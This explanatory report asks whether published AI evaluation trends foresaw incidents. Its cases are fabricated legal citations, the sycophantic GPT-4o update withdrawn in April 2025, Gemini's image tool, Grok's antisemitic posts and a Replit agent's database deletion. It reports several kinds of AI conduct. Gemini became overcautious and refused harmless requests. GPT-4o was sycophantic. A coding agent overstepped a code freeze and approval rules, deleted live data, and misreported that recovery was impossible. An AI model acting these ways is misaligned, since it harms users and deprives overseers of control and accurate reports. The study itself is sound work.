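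| Test | Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA | Remainder | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | Correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA | Remainder | 9% | 0% | 1% |

OpenAI said it expected o4-mini's poor results, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It attributed the gap between o1 and o3 to o3 making more claims overall, which leads to more correct claims and more false ones. OpenAI added that understanding the results would take more research.

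The table supports that explanation only in part. If the questions counted as neither correct nor hallucinated went unanswered, o1 answered 63% of PersonQA and got a quarter of those answers wrong, while o3 answered 92% and got 36% of them wrong. If o3 had answered as many questions with o1's error rate, it would have hallucinated on about 23% of the questions instead of 33%. Answering more often therefore accounts for a little under half of the rise. The rest may not mean that o3 was less reliable on any given question, because the extra questions it attempted were probably harder.

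How often a model answers matters a good deal in legal work. A lawyer loses some time if the model declines to give a precedent, but a model that answers every request will sometimes supply a fake one.

Neither test asks a model to draft a legal document, so o4-mini's 79% on SimpleQA does not mean that 79% of its citations would be false. Figures from different system cards are also hard to compare. OpenAI took its comparison figures from the latest versions of models already on the market, and it warned that they may vary slightly from those it published at launch. The 16% for o1 may therefore describe a somewhat different model from the one in o1's own card.

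### Rates for legal citations

Legal researchers have measured hallucination on legal questions, which is closer to the harm of fabricated citations in court. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites two early results. In one, general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time on legal questions. In the other, a Stanford team tested commercial legal research tools that search a collection of real documents and then write an answer from what they find. These tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations.

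The Stanford team ran its tests in 2024. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), nobody should cite the study against vendors in 2026, and it was out of date when it appeared, since the team acknowledged that it had not tested newer models and approaches. That is a fair objection to using the figures as current rates, but it doesn't affect their value as a warning in 2024.

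Two studies of different products can't show a trend, though. The best evidence on the trend is *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), which tested eight successive ChatGPT models on the same 92 prompts. Each prompt asked for a legal document like those that had led to trouble in real courts. The researchers looked up all the citations, more than 8,000, in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free repository of US court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the reference led to a case with a different name. They did not count real cases cited for claims those cases don't support, so their rates are lower bounds.

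The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the mid-2024 releases of GPT-4o, but later models did worse, and GPT-5.1, the newest of the eight models, reached 6.57%. The rise from 1.23% to 6.57% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). All eight were once the default for free ChatGPT users, so they are the models a person without a lawyer would most likely have used.

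One fake citation in a court document is enough to cause trouble. If each citation has the same independent chance *p* of being fake, a document with *n* citations contains at least one fake with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten citations each, 94% of documents would contain a fake at GPT-3.5's rate, 12% at the best GPT-4o rate and 49% at GPT-5.1's. Ten is realistic, because 8,000 citations over eight models and 92 prompts make about 11 per document if each model answered each prompt once.

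Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations into each document. At GPT-4o's rate, going from 10 citations to 20 raises the share of documents with at least one fake from 12% to 22%, though the published rate stays the same. The newer models also cite more obscure cases, which take longer to check. Other courts had cited the median GPT-3.5 case more than 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105.

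### How the court cases add up

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the most widely used list of these cases, the AI Hallucination Cases database. He began it in April 2025 after noticing, while teaching, how little data there was on legal hallucinations. The database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. It leaves out mere allegations, except for some that Charlotin includes at his discretion, and it does not attempt to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

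| Date | Decisions listed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| Late January 2026 | 912 | Charlotin |
| Late April 2026 | 1,352 | Charlotin |
| Mid-May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill AI |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

The October figure comes from Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company that downloaded the database and made its own counts. The November figure comes from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

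A running total can only go up, so it can't show whether the problem is getting worse. Liu and colleagues plotted cumulative filings in June 2026 and concluded that the trends "will not self-correct as models improve". But Robert's quarterly counts for 2026 fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) also reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters.

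Part of this fall may be an artefact, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. A copy of the page from late January listed 912 decisions, at least 50 of them from that month, so at most 862 were from before 2026. At least 82 earlier decisions have therefore been added since, an increase of nearly 10%. A similar increase would bring the third quarter of 2026 to a little over 410, still below the second quarter's current figure.

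The fourth-quarter slowdown is smaller than it looks. The list has 117 decisions from 54 days of the quarter, about two a day, against four a day in the third quarter. But between 10 October and 23 November the whole list grew by 150 entries, or 3.4 a day, because Charlotin was also adding decisions from earlier months. The slowdown looks real, but its size will be uncertain for some months.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 US cases for the first half of 2026, more than the 526 for all of 2025, and cites a projection by the company LawDistrict of 1,200 to 1,300 by the end of the year. Repeating the first half would give 1,148, so the projection assumed that the pace would keep rising, although worldwide quarterly counts were already falling.

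Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, "all things considered". In their blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson mention that 633,000 civil cases were pending in the US federal courts in 2025. The 526 US cases from that year equal less than 0.1% of that number. But the UNC Law Library points out that the list includes only cases in which someone was caught and the court reported it.

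### Who filed the fake citations, and with which model?

Pfefferkorn's Stanford study, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, covers 114 US cases from the database in which lawyers had filed the suspect papers, with rulings up to 7 October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms or government offices, of which half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases. Pfefferkorn connects the pattern with overwork and a lack of support staff, but she does not compare it with the share of all court filings that small practices produce. A further 160 US cases in her download involved people representing themselves. People representing themselves were still the larger group a year later, with 885 US entries against 587 for lawyers in Vaquill AI's count.

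Linking a fabricated citation to a published hallucination rate requires knowing which product the filer used, because each product has its own rate. Court records seldom show this, but the type of filer suggests an answer. Somebody without a lawyer probably uses a free chatbot, while a small firm might use the same one or pay for a legal research tool.

Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases (30%) named the tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Anthropic's Claude in five. By October 2026 the share had dropped to 20%, when Vaquill AI found a named tool in 117 of 587 US entries involving lawyers. About 57 of those 117 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. The database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" for most of the entries that don't name one.

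Even fewer entries give the model's version. Among the 50 latest entries in the January copy of the database, three name a tool (ChatGPT, ChatGPT-4o and Bloomberg Law), and only the ChatGPT-4o entry is specific enough to look up a hallucination rate. Knowing only that a lawyer used ChatGPT doesn't help much, because the rate in the test by Liu and colleagues ranged from 1.23% to about 25% depending on the version. GPT-4o belongs to the family whose early releases did best in that test, but it could still appear in the database if enough people used it.

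Courts have little reason to investigate which tool produced a fabricated citation, because whoever signs a filing is responsible for its citations. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a lawyer named two research services, Casetext and vLex, among her sources. The federal appeals court sanctioned her without finding out which, if either, had produced the errors.

### What could have produced the curve

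For court citations, there is evidence of change in three of the four terms that determine an incident count: exposure, the failure rate and the chance that someone records the harm.

Courts' exposure to AI-drafted filings grew. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings from the financial years 2008 to 2025. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33% of cases before generative AI became widely available and in 16.94% afterwards. Complaints whose style suggested AI drafting contained more citations and came disproportionately from first-time filers. The study doesn't prove that AI caused the whole increase, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose by only about half, far less than the database grew. But those plaintiffs could not have used generative AI before late 2022, so the number of AI-drafted filings must have grown far faster than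 the number of plaintiffs.

Recording also improved. Charlotin's list began in April 2025, so he had to find earlier cases retrospectively. He now combines reader referrals with targeted searches and automated extraction. His own citation checker contributed to at least one entry. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court had not established whether a brief contained fabrications, and the checker identified at least two. Westlaw and Lexis have also begun marking decisions that discuss unverifiable citations, which makes the cases easier to find, though their lists differ. In early June 2026, Lexis had 889 such decisions, Westlaw had 797, and Charlotin had 1,058 for the United States alone.

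Vaquill AI counted four US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The count rose about 52-fold from 2023 to 2025. If the filers had all used free ChatGPT, with ten citations per document, the share of documents containing a fake citation would have fallen from 94% to 49% over that period. By this rough calculation, use and detection together would have had to grow about 100-fold to produce the recorded rise.

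A higher hallucination rate may have contributed to the rise in the court total from 2024 to 2025. The total rose about 15-fold, and going from GPT-4o's rate to GPT-5.1's quadruples the share of documents with a fake citation. Other factors would still have to explain a rise of at least 3.5-fold. The fourfold increase also overstates the rate's contribution, because GPT-5.1 came out late in 2025 and could not have affected most of that year's decisions. Both calculations start from very small counts, and many filers used other tools, so the proportions are only rough.

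The 19% fall in cases from the first to the third quarter of 2026 is harder to explain. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. The series from Liu and colleagues stops at GPT-5.1, so it can't confirm that newer models fabricate fewer citations. Lawyers may have learned to check their filings after the previous year's sanctions. Some judges may also have stopped commenting on fake citations because they are no longer surprised by them. If so, those decisions would no longer appear in the database even though the fake citations continued.

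The errors may also have changed form. LawDistrict examined 3,609 errors in the database and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases are the easiest to catch because a search for them finds nothing, while catching a misrepresentation requires reading the decision. When Liu and colleagues tested AI systems as citation checkers, all but the weakest found more than 80% of invented cases and mismatched names, but weaker systems found only about half of the misquotations and misrepresentations. If models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the database will show a larger improvement than the courts experience. Keckley reports that Charlotin has recently warned about litigation risks beyond hallucinations.

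### Would the rates have helped a court in 2025?

In OpenAI's April 2025 table, o3's hallucination rate was double o1's. Anyone who had used this to predict more fabricated citations in court that year would have been right, but there is no good evidence that the higher rates caused the increase. eDiscovery Today reports 39 newly identified cases in May alone, the month after o3's release. Most of those filings were probably written before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model, so the increase had probably started without it.

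Fabrication rates for legal citations are much closer to the actual harm, but they would have misled the administrator about whether cases would rise or fall. A reader who knew in 2024 that the rate had fallen from around 25% to 1.23% would have expected fewer cases, but there were many more in 2025. A reader who saw the rate rebound to 6.57% would have expected a further rise in cases in 2026, but the quarterly numbers fell. Nobody could have made either forecast from this series, since Liu and colleagues published it only in June 2026.

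The tests were better at foreseeing the kind of failure, especially the Stanford test of legal research tools. By 2024 *Mata* had already shown that lawyers would file invented cases. The Stanford test showed that specialised products, which many lawyers trusted more than a chatbot, also made errors. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a filing with this problem in *United States v. Farris*. The lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw tool, and the court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal technology provider sponsors the tool.

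That warning was specific enough for courts to act on without a forecast of the number of cases. They could have required filers to confirm that every authority they cited exists, whichever tool they used. The Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require this in late May 2026, almost three years after *Mata*.

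## Did studies of sycophancy foresee the ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025?

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Researchers had by then been publishing measurements of sycophancy for more than two years. This incident is easier to examine than court cases involving invented citations, because OpenAI named the model, gave the dates and described the tests it had run before release. Court records seldom show which model invented a citation, so published rates of invented citations are hard to match to cases.

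### What the early studies measured

Perez and colleagues published the first influential trend in December 2022, measured on Anthropic's internal models. In their test, a user describes their background and beliefs, asks a question about politics, philosophy or language research, and offers a choice of answers. None of the answers is objectively correct, and the score is how often the model picks the one that fits the user's beliefs. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results as showing that larger models did this more often, up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size).

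Perez and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers and a preference model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the preference model rates highly. More of this training did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it.

Wei and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the same test on Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model. The researchers saw no clear reason why size had this effect, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the user's opinion.

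They also tested the models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest instruction-tuned model rejected the sums almost every time. When the user claimed to agree with a sum, all the models tended to agree too.

A reader of that paper could still have concluded that the products were fairly safe. In a footnote, Wei and colleagues reported that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments. They also found that extra training on made-up examples, in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth, cut agreement with the user by up to 10.0%. This training took between 20 minutes and six hours, depending on the size of the model.

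Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported more worrying results for products in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on open-ended tasks. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and when a user questioned a correct answer, they often apologised and sometimes changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who suggested a wrong answer could reduce accuracy by up to 27%, though GPT-4 was affected least.

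The same researchers then looked for a cause in the human preferences used for training. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although people also preferred truthful answers.

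Anthropic's preference model for Claude 2 had the same weakness. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of sycophancy increased during it.

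### Does sycophancy grow with scale?

Later work has mostly found that larger models are less sycophantic. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In one scenario, the model had to defend a position while the user kept disagreeing without giving a reason. On a measure of how long the model held out, with a maximum of five, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open model, scored 0.83 and the 72-billion version scored 4.90. Within model families, larger size reduced sycophancy by up to 81.4%.

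*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also found that larger models give in less often to a user's wrong opinion. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), the rate was lower for models with greater general ability, at least among the 12 models with a public ranking.

There are exceptions. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 accepted a wrong hint on 8 of 100 hard maths problems, while the much older GPT-3.5 accepted none. The paper suggests that a model needs some skill to build a plausible argument for a wrong answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 accepted the hint 24% to 32% of the time. Among models that interpret images, *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) found that total sycophancy mostly rose with size. *SyPS* (2026) found that models of similar size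 differ widely in how they react to social cues, so size alone predicts those reactions poorly.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one name for several behaviours. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three families of small open models through every stage of their training. On the opinion test from 2022, all three became more likely to agree with the user, matching the user's opinion about 72% of the time before any fine-tuning and 92% to 94% of the time when finished. But the same models became less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. They did so between 59% and 78% of the time at the start, and between 43% and 68% at the end.

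Even the result for models without fine-tuning is not settled. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that the result failed to replicate on OpenAI's models. The growth of sycophancy with model size is therefore one of the published trends that later reversed, at least for giving in to users on facts. That trend had little bearing on the April update, because OpenAI's explanations concern how it trained GPT-4o, not the model's size.

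### What OpenAI released and withdrew

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

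OpenAI had published a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). By then many users had reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

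OpenAI wrote on 2 May that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health and risky behaviour, but did not report that any particular person was harmed during those days. Under a strict definition of an incident, the update could therefore count as a near miss, though it reached a very large number of people.

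In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI said can favour more agreeable answers. Others involved fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

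Sharma and colleagues had found the same bias in human choices 18 months earlier, so this is the closest match between the research and the update. Researchers now dispute how much sycophancy in general comes from such choices. Yang and colleagues found that models had acquired at least 92% of their sycophancy before the training stage that uses preferences. That stage increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But the models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers did not train them on live ratings from ChatGPT's users. The study also concerns the usual level of sycophancy, whereas OpenAI had to explain why one version was worse than the previous one. A new reward could plausibly have caused that even if most sycophancy starts earlier.

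### Why the known trend did not stop the release

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the small group who tried it seemed to like it. Some staff who specialise in model behaviour talked to the model and thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests tracked it. It released the update based on the users' reactions.

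A research finding can stop a release only if the developer turns it into a test, runs the test on the exact version it plans to release, compares the score with the previous version's, and is willing to delay the release if the score is worse. OpenAI could have started from the code and test questions published by Perez and colleagues and then, in 2023, by Sharma and colleagues. But no sycophancy score existed for the new version, so nobody could see that it was worse than the old one.

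Knowing that assistants tend to be sycophantic could not replace that score, because the general trend applied equally to the old version, which OpenAI considered acceptable, and so could not show which version flattered more. Separate tests of each change would not have been enough either, if OpenAI is right that the changes did harm only in combination.

Inspecting the training data would not have been a reliable alternative. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy emerges gradually from a large preference dataset. Discarding more than 70% of the data produced the same amount of sycophancy, so there was no small set of bad examples to find. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that people's choices favour agreement only in some kinds of conversation, often ones where agreement is appropriate.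 The net effect depends on the mix of conversations in the data, so a developer has to measure the finished model.

The A/B test could even make a sycophantic model look better. Suppose a new version differs from the old one only in agreeing with the user more, and this affects 10% of side-by-side comparisons. Suppose it also raises the new version's chance of winning those comparisons from 50% to 56%, about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature. The new version would then win 50.6% of all comparisons, which the developer would see as a small gain in user satisfaction.

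Even a bad sycophancy score might not have stopped the release. The tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned malicious users and severe dangers. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress. After the withdrawal, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

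Outsiders had even less evidence, because there was no published figure for the updated model that they could compare with an earlier one. OpenAI publishes system cards for major launches, and this was the latest of several updates to a model released a year earlier. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had included too little in the release notes.

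### Would the existing tests have caught it?

The tests of 2022 and 2023 might have missed the update's sycophancy, because they mostly measured whether a model repeats an opinion or abandons a correct answer. A model can pass them and still encourage somebody to send an angry message or leave a job on impulse. Hong and colleagues, writing just after the withdrawal, argued that earlier studies could not adequately measure such real-world failures, because most looked only at factual answers in a single exchange.

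The paper's results for GPT-4o depended heavily on the test. In the debate scenario, GPT-4o appeared highly resistant to pressure, holding out for 4.67 turns out of five, compared with 4.47 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But when a user's question assumed an ugly stereotype and the user kept defending it, GPT-4o scored only 1.23, compared with 2.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper does not state whether it tested the withdrawn version.

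Elephant, a newer benchmark by Cheng and colleagues that Yang and colleagues used, measures behaviour closer to what went wrong. It scores open-ended advice for how often the model validates the user's emotions, avoids giving direct guidance, or accepts the user's account of a situation without question. It also presents disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, giving each one from both sides to test whether the model absolves both parties.

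The research had therefore described the kind of failure, and Sharma and colleagues had identified a likely cause, but OpenAI could not have learned from this work that this particular update would be worse than the last. OpenAI also wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen even a year earlier. Use was growing where flattery is most dangerous, and a sycophancy rate measured on maths problems or opinion polls would not have reflected that.

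### The warning about emotional reliance

In August 2024, OpenAI warned in its *GPT-4o System Card* about users who treat a model as a person and come to depend on it. The card covered the model's new ability to hold spoken conversations. During early testing, some users had spoken as if they had formed a bond with the model, including one who told it, "This is our last day together."

OpenAI thought these cases appeared benign but said it needed to investigate how such effects develop over longer periods. It suggested that talking to a model might help lonely people and might also reduce their need for human contact or affect healthy relationships. It said a model's ability to remember details about a user makes the product more compelling and dependence more likely.

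The passage reported an observation, not a trend, since it gave no rate and no comparison with an earlier model. By contrast, the same card reported a survey of more than 3,800 people that OpenAI had run on persuasion. The passage also appeared three months after the text version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT.

OpenAI did follow up the warning about emotional reliance. It wrote on 2 May 2025 that it was researching the subject but had not yet made this research part of the checks it runs before releasing a model. The studies of sycophancy had not become part of those checks either.

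When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users' reactions confirmed that some had become attached to it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed their protests. Some users treated GPT-4o as a particular person whose character no other model could reproduce, and one compared using its replacement to meeting someone new. People who protest in public are probably more attached than most users, so these posts don't show how common the attachment was.

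### The lawsuits

OpenAI also faces allegations of much more serious harms than attachment. Yang and colleagues list cases of reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that led to lawsuits against the company. They link these cases to sycophancy in general, not to the four days of the April update. Georgetown Law wrote its *Tech Brief* on the update in response to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling".

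The most recent official information on the lawsuits comes from the defendant, OpenAI. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) reported that a court had combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. The court had not yet assigned a judge to coordinate them, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had announced that they would file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, on the grounds that first filings often leave out relevant facts. At that stage the claims were allegations, and whether the model's behaviour contributed to any of the deaths was still in dispute.

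If the plaintiffs are right, the system card described part of the problem in advance. It discussed people becoming attached to the model and the possibility that long use would change them. That passage did not mention delusions or suicide, and its examples gave no reason to expect either. A reader in 2024 would have thought first of lonely people withdrawing from their friends.

### How many people might be at risk?

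OpenAI published its first estimates on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal plans or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap.

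OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. Of those totals, 0.15% is between 750,000 and 1.35 million people a week, and 0.07% is between 350,000 and 630,000. Most of these people may have come to ChatGPT with troubles it neither caused nor worsened, so the figures measure exposure rather than harm. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to detect, and that a system that finds most of them will also flag some people by mistake.

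In the same post, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 had improved on the version of 15 August. The table gives the failure rate on the automated test before and after the update (100% minus OpenAI's published score), the fall between the two, and OpenAI's estimate of the fall in real use. The last column shows how many fewer undesired answers clinicians found from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

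| Subject | Test failures, before and after | Fall in the test | Estimated fall in real use | Fall from GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73%, 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23%, 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50%, 3% | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

On two of the three subjects, test scores improved more than behaviour in real use did. One likely reason is that OpenAI built the new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models handled badly, as it explained in an addendum to GPT-5's system card. The old model was bound to score poorly on such tests, and almost any different model would have scored better.

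The estimates for real use avoid that problem, but OpenAI gave only the percentage by which the rate of bad answers fell, not the starting rate, so nobody outside the company can multiply the number of vulnerable users by the chance of a bad answer. The clinicians also disagreed on roughly a quarter of the answers they graded.

### What developers measure now

Fourteen months after the passage in the GPT-4o card, OpenAI made emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide part of its standard tests for future models. After GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the model's improvements without giving a figure. It also reported that poor answers during mental health emergencies had fallen by more than 25% from GPT-4o.

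In August 2026 an outside study, *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, reported sycophancy rates of 12% for OpenAI's GPT models, 11% for Google's Gemini models, 30% for Google's open Gemma models, 35% for Qwen and 40% for Mistral's models. Across all 17 models the rate was 13% on health but 32% on relationships and the workplace, the kind of personal advice that OpenAI had come to worry about. Because each company's figure averages several models, it can't show whether the newest is less sycophantic than the one before it.

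## Which incidents had no published trend before them?

Researchers had measured sycophancy before the April 2025 update, but before some other incidents a careful reader would have found no relevant series of measurements, or only one taken under different conditions. Google, xAI, Replit and OpenAI each had such an incident between 2024 and 2026. Nobody can search everything published, so the companies' own accounts of what went wrong are usually the best evidence of what they had not measured.

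### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. About three weeks later, it stopped the tool from generating pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the tool's apparent refusal to show white people. Critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024).

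Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to avoid known faults of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Because people worldwide use Gemini, Google also wanted a request for football players to produce people of varied ethnicity. The tuning did not allow for requests where variety is wrong, such as those for a historical scene or a named group. Over time, the model also became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused harmless requests.

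Google's correction for one known fault had therefore produced the opposite fault, and a published trend could easily have shown only the improvement. In an invented example, the share of general requests that produce a varied group rises from 20% to 90%, while accuracy on requests for a particular group or period falls from 95% to 60%. A developer that measured only variety would report success. Refusals create a similar problem, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of harmful requests.

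Raghavan does not mention any earlier test of historical requests. A tester who had thought to request a Viking would probably have found the fault in minutes. The model's growing caution would have been harder to catch, because a test on launch day could not have measured a later change.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on X, published posts praising Adolf Hitler and linking Jewish surnames to extremism. That evening xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

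Later that week, xAI explained that a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had added obsolete instructions to those Grok received (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). The instructions told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI identified these instructions through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes.

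On this account, the instructions were at fault, not the model. If xAI had published an accurate hate speech rate for Grok on 6 July, it would have described a different system from the one running two days later. OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o, by contrast, changed the model itself.

There are other explanations for the posts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The Verge reported that change the day before the antisemitic posts. Musk blamed Grok's readiness to comply with users, which is close to sycophancy, and xAI also found that Grok had been reinforcing hate speech already in a thread. These explanations are compatible. Research on sycophancy had therefore described part of this failure, but could not show how much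 a few lines of instructions would change Grok's behaviour.

There was also no published rate for Grok. xAI released Grok 4 and its earlier models without system cards, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Such tests usually concern weapons or hacking, so they probably did not measure antisemitism.

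The best public warning that Grok might fail again was its record of two similar failures within three months, which was better evidence than a test of the model would have been. In February 2025 users discovered instructions telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer attributed these to an employee's change. In May Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to stop employees from changing them without review.

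xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. When users asked the new model for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The name had spread because of the previous day's posts, so xAI could hardly have included this case in a test before release.

### Replit's deleted database

On 18 July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, posted that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his database. The agent had wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It did so during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes, and against instructions not to proceed without human approval. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that restoring the data would not work, but he then restored it himself.

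In later messages, the agent attributed the deletion to panic. A language model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other answer, so the explanation is poor evidence of the cause.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that an agent working in development, where programmers try out changes, had deleted data from production, the live system (quoted in SFist, 2025). Replit began automatically separating its development and production databases. It also improved its recovery tools and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change anything.

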